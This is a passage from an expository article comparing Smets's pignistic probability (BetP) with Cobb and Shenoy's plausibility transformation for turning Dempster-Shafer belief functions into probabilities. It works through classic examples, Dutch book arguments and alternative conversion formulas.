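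Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows how BetP and Jaffray's approach can lead to different choices. The urn holds 90 balls: 30 are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The mass function assigns 1/3 to red and 2/3 to {black, yellow}, so BetP gives each colour 1/3. Someone who follows BetP is therefore indifferent between a bet that pays $100 on red and one that pays $100 on black, and also between bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Most people prefer red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second, because those bets have known odds. No single probability distribution can produce both preferences, but Jaffray's approach can. Suppose a person values a certain $100 at 1 and an unknown chance at $100 at only 0.4. That person then values the bet on red at 0.333 and the bet on black at 0.267, and values "red or yellow" at 0.6 and "black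 or yellow" at 0.667.

Smets can reply that his theory is normative, so what most people do doesn't count against it. Denœux and Shenoy have an argument that doesn't depend on people's behavior. Suppose nothing is known about which of four states will occur, and two acts have the following payoffs.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | $0 | $1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
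| Second act | $0 | $0 | $999 | $1,000 |

The first act never pays less than the second and sometimes pays more. But if we keep only the set of possible prizes, the first act offers {$0, $1, $1,000} and the second {$0, $999, $1,000}. Equal division over the prizes values the acts at about $334 and $666, so the worse act ranks higher. Equal division over the four states values them at $500.25 and $499.75, which ranks them correctly. The example therefore counts against converting beliefs to probabilities at the level of prizes. A follower of Smets can avoid the problem by converting at the level of states, but the decision then depends on choosing the right frame.

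### Equal division and the principle of indifference

The principle of indifference, associated with Laplace, gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to prefer one to another. BetP applies it inside each focal set, and Smets calls the result a generalised principle of insufficient reason. The evidence fixes the masses, and BetP splits equally only the mass that the evidence leaves undivided. A vacuous mass function, however, leaves all the mass undivided, so BetP splits all of it equally across the frame. In the earlier example of the five possible targets, this brings back the dependence on the frame that the vacuous mass function had avoided, and the betting probability of a base is again 1/2 or 3/5.

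Denœux shows how such a dependence can reverse a decision. One property investment pays 49, 70 and 2 under three economic scenarios, and another pays 22, 76 and 25. The investor knows nothing about which scenario will occur. If the three scenarios are given equal probabilities, the second investment has the higher average, 41 against 40.3. If the investor splits the first scenario according to whether there is life on Mars and gives the resulting four states equal probabilities, the first investment averages 42.5 and the second 36.25. On learning that Mars is lifeless, the investor would switch back to the second.

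In this case, Smets would convert beliefs to probabilities on a betting frame, whose elements are the finest possibilities on which a person could place separate stakes. The two versions of the first scenario always pay the same, so they count as one element, and whether there is life on Mars no longer affects the result. Denœux replies that it is often unclear how to choose the frame, and that people who use BetP often overlook the choice.

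Smets accepts that equivalent statements can get different probabilities in different betting frames. A guard at a power plant sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, the first means that circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the second means that circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. He would bet on C1 with probability 1/2 and on D1 with probability 1/3. The next page tells him that C is in state C1 exactly when D is in state D1. For Smets, neither probability has to change. The guard's beliefs in the two statements are equal, as equivalence requires, since both are 0, and the betting probabilities differ because the frames do. If someone offered him bets on both circuits together, though, he would need one frame for all of them. It would have to be the finer frame, with states D1, D2 and D3, because the stakes on D2 and D3 could differ. C1 would then also get probability 1/3.

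The right betting frame may differ from the set of outcomes being bet on, even when that set is fixed. Suppose that all a person knows about three outcomes is that the first has a probability of at most 1/2. The corresponding belief function assigns 1/2 to the other two outcomes together and 1/2 to the whole frame, and converting it to pignistic probabilities gives the first outcome 1/6. In the 1994 paper, Smets calls this strategy erroneous. The person is also uncertain about the probability distribution itself, and the betting frame has to reflect that. The right answer, 2/9, comes from treating all distributions as equally likely, ruling out those that break the constraint, and averaging the rest.

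Nic Wilson worked out how betting probabilities vary when the frame is not fixed. With three suspects, Mary's betting probability is a third of the 0.2 on the whole frame, or 0.067. Splitting Mary into "Mary acting alone" and "Mary with an accomplice" raises it to 0.1, and further splits bring it arbitrarily close to 0.2, whereas splitting the two men instead brings it towards 0. These limits, 0 and 0.2, are Mary's belief and plausibility. Over all possible refinements, the expected value of any bet likewise ranges between its lowest and highest values under the distributions compatible with the belief function. The probability-bounds reading derives the belief function from that set of distributions, whereas Smets starts from the belief function, and the same set appears as the range of betting probabilities that different frames produce.

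## The plausibility transformation: a probability that agrees with Dempster's rule

Smets derived BetP from conditions about mixtures, in which a coin toss decides which of two belief functions a person adopts. None of those conditions concerns combining independent evidence, so BetP need not agree with Dempster's rule, and usually doesn't. In 1989 Frans Voorbraak proposed a conversion that does. Cuzzolin (2009), in *Credal semantics of Bayesian transformations*, thinks Voorbraak was probably the first to look for one. Voorbraak called the result a Bayesian approximation and wanted it to save computation. Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, call the same conversion the plausibility transformation and claim that the probabilities are an equivalent encoding of the belief function, not an approximation.

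The conversion rescales the plausibilities of single elements so that they sum to 1:

Pl_P(x) = Pl({x}) / Σ Pl({y}), over all elements y of Θ

In the murder case, Peter and John have plausibility 1 and Mary has 0.2. Dividing by their sum, 2.2, gives Peter and John 0.455 each and Mary 0.091, whereas BetP gives them 0.467 each and Mary 0.067. The plausibility transformation counts the mass of 0.2 on the whole frame in full for each suspect, while BetP splits it equally among the three. If the mass function is already a probability distribution, both conversions leave it unchanged.

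Daniel has proposed rescaling the beliefs of single elements instead. Cobb and Shenoy reject this because it ignores every focal set with more than one element. The second source in the running example has 0.4 on {b} and 0.6 on the whole frame, so this conversion would make b certain. In the murder case, the belief in each single suspect is 0, so the conversion is undefined.

### The theorem and its proof

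Suppose that Dempster's rule combines m1 and m2 into m. The theorem is that applying the plausibility transformation to m gives the same probabilities as transforming m1 and m2 separately, multiplying the two distributions element by element and rescaling, which is the Bayesian way to combine them. In the proof, the plausibility of a single element x equals its commonality, the total mass on the sets that contain x. Dempster's rule multiplies commonalities and divides by 1 − K, so Pl({x}) = Pl1({x}) · Pl2({x}) / (1 − K). The factor 1 − K is the same for every x, and so are the sums used to turn Pl1 and Pl2 into probabilities. Rescaling to a total of 1 cancels these factors, so both methods give the same distribution.

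The result extends to any number of sources, because the rule can combine them one at a time. Both routes also fail in the same case, when K = 1. No focal set of one source then shares an element with a focal set of the other, so every product of plausibilities is 0.

The proof works only for single elements. In the running example, both sources give {a, b} a plausibility of 1, and multiplying these values and dividing by 0.8 would give 1.25, but plausibility cannot exceed 1.

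BetP doesn't commute with Dempster's rule because it divides each set's mass by the size of the set, and intersecting sets can change those sizes. When {a, b} is intersected with {b}, b gets the whole product of their masses if the analyst combines first, but only half of it if the analyst converts first. When {a} is intersected with the whole three-element frame, converting first leaves a with only a third of the product. Because these losses differ from pair to pair, rescaling can't undo them.

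The table shows both conversions on the running example.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pl_P of the first source | 0.588 | 0.294 | 0.118 |
| Pl_P of the second source | 0.273 | 0.455 | 0.273 |
| Pl_P, converting first and then multiplying | 0.492 | 0.410 | 0.098 |
| Pl_P, combining first and then converting | 0.492 | 0.410 | 0.098 |
| BetP of the first source | 0.717 | 0.217 | 0.067 |
| BetP of the second source | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
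| BetP, converting first and then multiplying | 0.500 | 0.453 | 0.047 |
| BetP, combining first and then converting | 0.5375 | 0.4125 | 0.05 |

Peter's alibi in the murder case shows the same pattern. BetP gave John a probability of 0.9 when the conversion came after the alibi and 0.875 when it came before. Pl_P gives him 1/1.2, or about 0.833, in either order.

Smets would not be troubled by this, since he used the alibi to argue that conversion should wait until all the evidence is in. Cobb and Shenoy find his answer unsatisfactory because decisions and inference are interleaved, and each decision creates or changes the uncertainties that later decisions face. But a person can place a bet using BetP and keep the belief function for later, so their objection is strongest when the belief function is no longer available, for instance when a sensor has passed on only its probabilities. The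 comparison proves that BetP cannot replace a belief function in later combinations, but Smets never said that it could. Cobb and Shenoy are also more guarded about the examples in their journal version, *On the plausibility transformation method for translating belief function models* (2006), where they say only that BetP's results in some examples "appear to be inconsistent with Dempster's rule".

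### Combining with a probability distribution

Voorbraak showed that replacing a belief function with Pl_P does not change the result of combining it with an ordinary probability distribution p, because the combined probability of x is proportional to p(x) · Pl({x}). Replacing it with BetP can change the result. When the running example's second source is combined with p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), Dempster's rule leaves a and b tied at 5/12, but multiplying p by the source's BetP and normalizing gives (0.3125, 0.5625, 0.125), which clearly favours b.

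If p is uniform over the frame, the product is proportional to Pl({x}). Dempster's rule therefore gives Pl_P when it combines a belief function with a uniform distribution.

Pl_P is the only conversion that commutes with Dempster's rule and leaves every probability distribution unchanged. Let T be any such conversion. Combining m with an even distribution gives Pl_P, which is already a probability distribution, so T leaves it unchanged. Because T commutes with the rule, the result must also equal T(m) combined with an even distribution, which is T(m). Hence T(m) is Pl_P. *Fractal-based Belief Entropy* (2020) describes Pl_P as the only conversion consistent with Dempster's rule, which is true if conversions must leave probability distributions unchanged. Cobb and Shenoy conjectured that Pl_P alone satisfies four properties, namely commuting with the rule and three others about repeated evidence.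 As they state it, the conjecture is false. Squaring the plausibilities before rescaling them also satisfies all four properties, because the square of a product is the product of the squares.

### Cheaper computation

Combining two mass functions on a frame of ten elements can take more than a million multiplications. If the analyst only wants the final Pl_P, ten multiplications and a rescaling are enough. *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2018) also points out this reduction in computation.

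The saving is limited when a frame combines several questions and the analyst wants the answer to only one. Cobb and Shenoy give an example about a missile threat with three possible states of visibility (v1, v2, v3) and two possible kinds of guidance (g1, g2). The mass function on the six combinations puts 0.6 on {(v1, g1), (v1, g2)}, 0.3 on {(v1, g1), (v2, g1)} and 0.1 on the whole frame. Only the 0.3 distinguishes between the kinds of guidance. It supports g1, and the other 0.7 is uncommitted. The plausibilities of g1 and g2 are therefore 1 and 0.7, so Pl_P gives g1 a probability of 0.588. Converting the six combinations first and then adding the probabilities of those with g1 gives 0.625.

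BetP gives g1 0.65 by both routes in this example, but the two routes can also disagree for BetP. If all the mass were on {(v1, g1), (v1, g2), (v2, g1)}, BetP would give g1 2/3 if the analyst converted before dropping visibility and 1/2 if the analyst converted afterward. With Pl_P, the analyst has to reduce each mass function to the question of interest before converting it. Cobb and Shenoy prove that this is safe when the sources share only the variables in that question.

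### Plausibility as likelihood

Under Dempster's rule, the plausibilities of single elements behave like likelihoods in Bayes' theorem. Plausibilities from independent sources multiply, and multiplying them by a prior and rescaling gives the posterior.

Dempster's 1968 paper *A Generalization of Bayesian Inference* (Dempster, 2008) combines upper and lower probabilities for sample and prior information. Cobb and Shenoy report Dempster's view that the upper probability is the appropriate likelihood function and contains all the information in the sample. Halpern and Fagin distinguish belief functions that represent evidence from those that generalise probability, and for the first kind they give the plausibility of a hypothesis as its likelihood divided by the largest likelihood of any hypothesis.

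Suppose a coin is either fair or double-headed, and it lands heads. The likelihoods, 1/2 and 1, serve as the plausibilities, which gives a mass of 1/2 to "double-headed" and 1/2 to the whole frame. After ten heads in ten tosses, the plausibility of a fair coin is 1/1,024, and Pl_P gives it a probability of 1/1,025. A Bayesian who started with even odds gets the same probability. BetP gives a fair coin 1/4 after each toss taken alone, and multiplying the ten results and normalizing gives about 1/59,050, which overstates the evidence against a fair coin more than fiftyfold. Combining the ten tosses before applying BetP gives 1/2,048. Smets could also get 1/1,025 by combining the even prior with the evidence before converting, so the two transformations differ in whether the prior is stated or built into the conversion.

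*A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014) uses the same two kinds of coin to distinguish evidence from belief. Without a prior, the tosses don't determine a probability that the coin is fair, even if they strongly favor one kind of coin. The logic therefore uses a weight of evidence between 0 and 1, which Dempster's rule can combine with a prior if one becomes available. On this view, Pl_P is a likelihood written as a probability distribution, and someone who bets on it assumes equal priors.

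Walley (1987) concluded in *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence* that Dempster's rule is not generally suitable for combining independent observations with each other or with prior beliefs. This criticism applies less to Pl_P than to the rest of the theory, because Pl_P uses only the plausibilities of single elements, and for those the rule multiplies likelihoods just as a Bayesian would. The belief that the rule gives to larger sets has no such counterpart in Bayes' theorem.

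### Repeating the same evidence

Cobb and Shenoy also argue from the case of many independent pieces of evidence that all have the same mass function. Combining n of them raises each element's plausibility to the nth power, apart from a common factor. If one element is more plausible than all the others, its belief and its Pl_P both approach 1 as n grows. In the running example, the combined mass function gives a and b plausibilities of 0.75 and 0.625, a ratio of 1.2. Combining ten copies of it makes a about 6 times as plausible as b, and combining thirty makes a about 237 times as plausible. BetP can favour a different element from the one whose belief approaches 1, as it does in an example with seventy hypotheses.

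When several elements tie for most plausible, the result is harder to judge. Cobb and Shenoy give an example with six hypotheses and masses of 0.10 on {h1, h5}, 0.20 on {h1, h6}, 0.30 on {h2, h3, h4}, 0.04 on {h5, h6} and 0.36 on the whole frame. Each of h1, h2, h3 and h4 has plausibility 0.66. As more copies of this belief function are combined by Dempster's rule, the masses on {h1} and {h2, h3, h4} each approach 1/2. If Pl_P is repeatedly multiplied by itself and normalized, the probabilities of h1, h2, h3 and h4 each approach 1/4. BetP starts with 0.21 on h1 and 0.16 on each of the other three, and the same procedure brings the probability of h1 toward 1.

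Cobb and Shenoy count this in favour of Pl_P, because the four elements remain equally plausible. But Dempster's rule gives h1 a belief of 1/2, and Pl_P gives it a probability of 1/4. Applying BetP once, to the final mass function, gives h1 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. So Pl_P preserves the relative plausibility of single elements under Dempster's rule, but it can give an element a probability lower than its belief.

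### The concession about bounds

BetP always gives an element a probability between its belief and its plausibility, but Pl_P may not. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, the plausibilities of red, black and yellow are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, so Pl_P gives red a probability of 0.2, even though exactly a third of the balls are known to be red.

Cobb and Shenoy accept that BetP is the proper conversion if belief and plausibility are lower and upper bounds on a probability. Cuzzolin's description of BetP as the centre of mass of the compatible distributions supports this view. More exactly, BetP is an average of the extreme compatible distributions. Each ordering of the elements produces one extreme distribution, in which all the mass of each focal set goes to whichever of its elements comes first. Over all orderings, each element of a set comes first equally often, so the average divides the set's mass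 equally among its elements.

Cobb and Shenoy add that anyone who reads belief functions as bounds shouldn't use Dempster's rule, which Fagin and Halpern's results and the three prisoners problem had already shown to be unsuitable for bounds. By their argument, one should use either Dempster's rule with Pl_P or probability bounds with BetP. Smets had instead kept the multiplication of masses, rejected the bounds and converted with BetP. Cobb and Shenoy say that their paper doesn't concern his model, so they don't refute his position as long as he converts only at the end.

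The 0.2 in the urn example arises because Pl_P equals the result of combining a belief function with a uniform distribution. Using Pl_P therefore amounts to assuming that the three colours are equally likely beforehand and counting the urn's contents as evidence about them. But the contents already fix the prior probability of red, so this applies a second prior on top of the one the urn supplies.

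Zhou, Qin and Du (2017), in *Plato's Cave in the Dempster-Shafer land*, build a theory on this difference. They apply BetP to a belief function that represents what a person already believes, and Pl_P to one that represents new evidence. Their update rule multiplies masses and intersects sets as Dempster's does, but it also multiplies each product by the fraction of the prior's focal set that remains after the intersection. For example, when prior mass on {a, b} is combined with evidence for {b}, the product is halved. The BetP of the updated belief always equals the BetP of the prior multiplied by the Pl_P of the evidence and rescaled to sum to 1.

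If the running example's first source is the prior and the second is the evidence, their rule gives betting probabilities of (0.626, 0.316, 0.058). Reversing the roles gives (0.370, 0.556, 0.074), which makes b the most probable. To use their rule, the analyst must know which belief function is the prior; Dempster's rule does not require this. The scaling also affects someone with no prior beliefs. Evidence that puts 1/3 on a claim, 1/3 on its negation and 1/3 on the frame leaves that person with 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, whereas under Dempster's rule the person would adopt the evidence unchanged.

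## Where the two transformations disagree

BetP and Pl_P agree on complete ignorance and on any belief function that is already a probability distribution. On other belief functions, they can differ by a factor of forty or more. Smets and his co-authors introduced the three examples that have become the usual tests, and Cobb and Shenoy used each one to argue against BetP.

### A coin and three assassins

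A Godfather who wants an informant dead has three assassins, Peter, Paul and Mary. He tosses a fair coin and sends Mary if it lands heads or one of the two men if it lands tails, but nobody knows how he chooses between the two. After the murder, the district attorney learns about this procedure and must decide whom to indict. The mass function puts 0.5 on {Mary} and 0.5 on {Peter, Paul}.

| | Bel | Pl | BetP | Pl_P |
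|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Peter | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Paul | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 |

Mary's belief and plausibility both equal 0.5, the chance of heads, and BetP gives her the same value. Pl_P gives her 1/3, because it uses only the three plausibilities, which are equal. Cobb and Shenoy defend this as the more cautious answer. They argue that BetP assumes the Godfather picks between the men at random, whereas he may always prefer Peter. That is a fair criticism of BetP's 1/4 for Peter, but it doesn't support 1/3 for Mary, because her chance of being sent does not depend on how he picks between the men.

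Rolf Haenni raised a related objection in correspondence with Cobb and Shenoy. Heads is an argument for Mary, and no evidence supports Peter or Paul individually, yet Pl_P reflects only the arguments against each suspect. Cobb and Shenoy answer that the argument for Mary is the same fact as the argument against the men, so using both would count the coin toss twice. They add that plausibilities contain all the information in a belief function. This is true of the plausibilities of all sets, but Pl_P uses only those of single elements. If heads sent Peter and tails sent Paul or Mary, the three single plausibilities would still be 0.5, so Pl_P would be the same for both procedures.

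Suppose Peter then produces a solid alibi. Dempster's rule gives Mary and Paul 0.5 each. Converting with Pl_P and then conditioning gives the same result, but converting with BetP and then conditioning gives Mary 2/3 and Paul 1/3. Smets would condition before converting, so he also gets 0.5 for each.

Whether 0.5 is correct depends on what the alibi shows. If Peter was unavailable when the Godfather chose, the Godfather would have sent Paul on tails, and Mary's probability is 1/2. If Peter was available and the alibi shows only that he wasn't sent, her probability is 1/(2 − q), where q is the chance that the Godfather picks Peter after tails. That is 2/3 if he picks at random, and it approaches 1 if he nearly always picks Peter.

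### Seventy hypotheses

In 2002 Smets offered a belief function on seventy hypotheses as a counterexample to Pl_P. It puts 0.30 on {h1}, 0.01 on {h2} and 0.69 on {h2, ..., h70}. BetP gives h1 a probability of 0.30 and h2 a probability of 0.01 + 0.69/69 = 0.02, so h1 is fifteen times as likely as h2. The plausibilities of h1 and h2 are 0.30 and 0.70, so under Pl_P h2 is 2.33 times as likely as h1.

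Smets thought that BetP gave the more appropriate answer. Cobb and Shenoy disagree, because BetP spreads the 0.69 evenly over 69 hypotheses and nothing in the evidence supports an even spread. They also apply their argument from repeated evidence. Combining 500 copies of the evidence by Dempster's rule makes h2 almost certain, which agrees with Pl_P, whereas multiplying BetP by itself favours h1.

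The repetition argument works only against someone who converts each piece of evidence separately. Smets would combine the pieces first and convert once. After three pieces this gives h1 a probability of 0.073 and h2 0.052, and after four it gives h1 0.033 and h2 0.067, so his procedure also comes to favour h2. The remaining dispute is over which hypothesis a single piece favours.

Pl_P's absolute values are hard to defend as betting probabilities. The seventy plausibilities add up to 47.92, and dividing by that sum gives h1 a probability of 0.006 and h2 a probability of 0.015. No focal set except {h1} contains h1, so its belief and plausibility are both 0.30, just as Mary's were both 0.5. Someone who priced bets with Pl_P would accept odds of about 159 to 1 against h1, even though the evidence supports h1 to degree 0.30.

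### Thirty sensors

The third example, by Delmotte and Smets, has thirty sensors that report whether an approaching target is a friend or a foe. A working sensor is always right, and nothing is known about the readings of a broken one. Eleven high-quality sensors each work with probability 0.99, and nineteen low-quality sensors each work with probability 0.90. Ten high-quality sensors and one low-quality sensor report a friend. The other high-quality sensor and the other eighteen low-quality sensors report a foe.

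If the target is a friend, all nineteen sensors that reported a foe must be broken, which has probability 0.01 × 0.1¹⁸ = 10⁻²⁰. If it is a foe, the other eleven must be broken, which has probability 0.01¹⁰ × 0.1 = 10⁻²¹. Dempster's rule therefore favours "friend" by 10 to 1 and gives it a belief of 0.909.

| Method | Odds from one high-quality report | Odds from one low-quality report | Probability of a friend |
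|---|---|---|---|
| Combine all reports, then use either conversion | | | 0.909 |
| Convert each report with Pl_P, then multiply | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 0.909 |
| Convert each report with BetP, then multiply | 199 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 0.082 |

BetP nearly doubles the odds from every report, because it gives half of the uncommitted mass to the side the sensor favours. More sensors reported a foe, so the doublings compound in that direction and reverse the result.

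Both sides accept 0.909 but draw different conclusions from it. According to Cobb and Shenoy, the belief function literature uses this example to show that a probability model goes wrong where belief functions succeed. Cobb and Shenoy reply that the error comes from building the probability model with BetP. Neither conclusion counts against Smets, whose own procedure also gives 0.909.

The right answer can also be 0.082. Suppose a broken sensor is equally likely to report "friend" or "foe". A high-quality sensor then reports "friend" with probability 0.995 when the target is a friend and 0.005 when it is a foe. These are BetP's numbers, and Bayes' theorem with even prior odds gives 0.082. If broken sensors instead report "friend" 40% of the time, Bayes' theorem gives 0.96. The answer depends heavily on how broken sensors behave, which the example doesn't specify. Laskey made the general point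 with her two situations that share a belief function but have different Bayesian probabilities. Any conversion that uses only the belief function must give both situations the same answer, so it must be wrong about at least one.

Both explanations of the readings are almost impossible, so an engineer would probably distrust the stated reliabilities before accepting any of these figures. Smets's unnormalised rule would leave nearly all the mass on the empty set, which he intended as a warning.

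### Losing bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. Smets accepts the Dutch book argument that a bettor needs probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces this argument to a passing remark in Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability".

Cobb and Shenoy concede that someone who repeatedly bet on Mary at Pl_P's odds would be open to a Dutch book. At those odds, a ticket that pays $1 if Mary is the assassin costs 33 cents. Someone who sells such tickets pays out on half of them and loses an average of 17 cents a ticket. A single set of bets on the three suspects cannot guarantee a loss, because Pl_P obeys the laws of probability, but adding a bet on the coin can. With only heads and tails in the frame, Pl_P gives heads 1/2, so the person buys a ticket on heads for 50 cents and sells one on Mary for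 33 cents. Because Mary is the assassin exactly when the coin lands heads, the payouts cancel and the person loses 17 cents however the coin lands.

In Cobb and Shenoy's counter-case against BetP, a bettor backs Mary against Peter at odds of 2 to 1, with the bet void if Paul did it. If the Godfather always prefers Peter, the bettor wins $1 on heads and loses $2 on tails, an average loss of 50 cents. Cobb and Shenoy conclude that betting losses count against every conversion. But the loss under Pl_P is more damaging, because the opponent needs to know only that the coin is fair, which the bettor also knows. A bettor who uses BetP loses only to an opponent who knows the Godfather's habits, and a well-informed opponent can beat anyone's probabilities.

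BetP can also lead to a certain loss when a person uses it to price bets on two frames. Smets's power-plant guard, who gave probability 1/2 to state C1 and 1/3 to the equivalent state D1, would lose 17 cents for certain if he bought a ticket on C1 and sold one on D1 at those prices. Smets's remedy is to price both bets on the finer frame, which does no harm when the guard knows nothing about the circuits. The same remedy would also protect a user of Pl_P, but that user would then have to give a fair coin a 1/3 chance of landing heads.

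Smets faces a harder problem when the bettor learns something between bets. Suppose a detective will announce tomorrow whether Peter was the assassin. A bookmaker offers a ticket that pays $1 if Mary did it and refunds the price if Peter did it. Under BetP, this ticket is worth 0.5/0.75, or 67 cents, today. If the detective clears Peter, the ticket is worth 50 cents tomorrow under Smets's rules, so the bettor sells it back at that price and loses 17 cents. To profit in the other case too, the bookmaker also sells the bettor a ticket that pays 17 cents if Peter is cleared, at BetP's price of 12.5 cents. The bettor then loses 12.5 cents whatever the detective announces.

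*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* explains when this kind of loss is possible. Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that a bookmaker cannot guarantee it against a person who chooses new probabilities only after the news arrives, because the bookmaker has to know the updating rule beforehand. Smets published his rule, so this exception does not help him. Snow (1998) criticized his model on these grounds in *The Vulnerability of the Transferable Belief Model to Dutch Books*. Zhou and Feng repeat the criticism in *Extend Transferable Belief Models with Probabilistic Priors* and blame the separation of believing from betting.

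Parsons, who had discussed Snow's work in a book, later published a message in which Smets said that his 1993 paper had already "described and solved" the problem. The paper's title says that no Dutch book can be built against his model, even though it doesn't update by Bayes' rule. One defence available to his followers is that a bettor can look ahead and refuse to pay 67 cents today for a ticket they know will be worth 50 cents after the announcement. This prevents the loss, but BetP then no longer sets the price at which the person will bet, which is what Smets introduced it to do.

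### How the frame is cut

Under complete ignorance, Pl_P depends on the choice of frame just as BetP does. If we have no evidence about whether a distant planet has life, both assign life a probability of 1/2 on the frame {life, no life}, but 2/3 if the analyst splits life into "only microbes" and "larger organisms". This dependence is therefore not a reason to prefer Pl_P to BetP.

Cobb and Shenoy also show how much information the two transformations lose. On a frame of three answers, one mass function is vacuous, one puts 1/3 on each answer, and one puts 1/6 on each answer and 1/2 on the frame. BetP and Pl_P give every answer 1/3 in all three cases, so complete ignorance becomes indistinguishable from knowing that the answers are equally likely.

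When the evidence is informative, the two transformations respond differently to a change of frame. The table compares them on the seventy-hypothesis example, with the possibilities from h3 to h70 divided more or less finely.

| Answers from h3 to h70 | BetP of h1 | BetP of h2 | Pl_P of h1 | Pl_P of h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped as 1 | 0.30 | 0.355 | 0.178 | 0.414 |
| Grouped as 2 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.126 | 0.294 |
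| All 68 separate | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.015 |

BetP gives h1 a probability of 0.30 in every row, but its ranking of h1 and h2 reverses between the first row and the second. Pl_P always makes h2 2.33 times as probable as h1, but its probability for h1 falls from 0.178 to 0.006. This fits the reading of Pl_P as a likelihood, because listing more hypotheses changes probabilities but not the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses already listed.

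Zhou and Feng propose removing BetP's dependence on the frame by adding a prior probability distribution. If the prior gives life a probability of 1/2, splitting life into two kinds divides that 1/2 between them and the total stays the same. Their method also separates the mass function that represents new evidence from the one used for decisions, which includes the prior. It works, but the analyst must supply a prior, which many people adopted belief functions to avoid.

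### Other conversions

Daniel (2005), in *On Probabilistic Transformations of Belief Functions*, surveys the alternatives. Most of them keep the mass on each single element and divide the mass on larger sets by some proportional rule. Daniel and J. J. Sudano independently proposed dividing it in proportion to the beliefs of the single elements, and both also proposed using their plausibilities. Cuzzolin's intersection probability starts from each element's belief and moves every element the same fraction of the way towards its plausibility:

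P(x) = Bel({x}) + β · [Pl({x}) − Bel({x})]

β is the fraction that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the running example, with combined masses of 0.375 on {a}, 0.25 on {b}, 0.225 on {a, b} and 0.15 on the frame, β is 0.375/0.9, or about 0.417.

| Conversion | a | b | c | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pl_P | 0.492 | 0.410 | 0.098 | 1.36 |
| Intersection probability | 0.531 | 0.406 | 0.063 | 1.26 |
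| BetP | 0.538 | 0.413 | 0.050 | 1.22 |
| Proportional to plausibilities | 0.571 | 0.414 | 0.015 | 1.08 |
| Proportional to beliefs | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.97 |

All five rank the answers in the same order here, but conversions can also disagree about the order. In an example that Daniel adapts from Dempster, a partly hidden map shows water on 60% of its area and land on 15%. A second map shows 70% water and 25% land. BetP gives water a probability of 0.725 on both maps. Pl_P gives water a higher probability on the second map (0.714, against 0.68 on the first), while rescaling the beliefs gives it a higher probability on the first (0.80, against 0.737 on the second).

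Sudano proposed pooling all the mass on sets with more than one element and dividing it among the single elements in proportion to their plausibility, and claimed that the results would stay between belief and plausibility. Daniel found a counterexample, with a mass of 0.1 on each of {a}, {b} and {c} and 0.7 on {a, b}. The formula gives c a probability of 0.141, although its plausibility is 0.1.

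Daniel also proved that no conversion both commutes with Dempster's rule and always stays between belief and plausibility. Such a conversion would have to be Pl_P, which sometimes goes outside those bounds. He concluded that Smets is right given his assumptions, and Cobb and Shenoy are right given theirs. A person who wants to place a bet should use BetP, and a person who will later combine the probabilities with others by Dempster's rule should use Pl_P.

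Dezert, Han and colleagues, in *Hierarchical DSmP transformation for decision-making under uncertainty*, pass mass down from larger sets to smaller ones in proportional steps, much as an earlier stepwise method of Daniel's did. Seyedin and Shahpari (2015), in *A Study on Properties of Dempster-Shafer Theory to Probability Theory transformations*, checked nine transformations against five conditions taken from Cobb and Shenoy. None met the condition that dropping an irrelevant question before the transformation should give the same probabilities as dropping it afterward.

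Engineers usually ranked the many available conversion formulas by Shannon entropy, which measures how much uncertainty a probability distribution leaves. They considered the conversion with the lowest entropy the best because they reasoned that it makes decisions easiest. *Evaluation of Probability Transformations of Belief Functions for Decision Making* questions this standard. *Is Entropy Enough to Evaluate the Probability Transformation Approach of Belief Function?* tests it by constructing a conversion that minimises uncertainty directly.

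Low entropy is a flawed standard because a formula can achieve it by adding information that the evidence doesn't contain, as the assassin example shows. The lowest-entropy distributions compatible with the evidence give 0.5 to Mary, 0.5 to either Peter or Paul, and 0 to the other man. Their entropy is 1 bit, against 1.5 for BetP, but they rule out one man without any evidence. In the table above, the conversion with the lowest entropy likewise gives c a probability of 0, although c has a plausibility of 0.15.

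### Deciding without a conversion

A person can also choose between acts without converting the belief function at all. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* describes two basic criteria. Let u(x) be the value of an act's result if the answer is x. The lower expected utility takes the worst value in each focal set, and the upper expected utility takes the best:

Lower = Σ m(A) · min u(x), over x in A

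Upper = Σ m(A) · max u(x), over x in A

If all the mass is on one set, maximising the lower value means choosing the act with the best worst-case result, and maximising the upper value means choosing the act with the best best-case result. If the mass function is an ordinary probability distribution, the two values are equal, and maximising either one maximises expected utility. For a ticket that pays 1 if a given answer is true, the lower and upper values are the answer's belief and plausibility.

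| Ticket on | Lower | Upper | BetP | Pl_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Peter | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| h1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| h2 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.015 |

The ticket on Mary is at least as good as the ticket on Peter by both criteria, which supports BetP's ranking over the tie that Pl_P gives. The choice between the tickets on h1 and h2 depends on the bettor's attitude, since a cautious person prefers h1 and a bold one prefers h2. Someone in between can take a weighted average of the two values, as Jaffray's theory allows, and will prefer h1 if the lower value gets a weight above 0.58. This choice is implicit in the formulas that produce BetP's ratio of 15 to 1 and Pl_P's ratio of 2.33 to 1.

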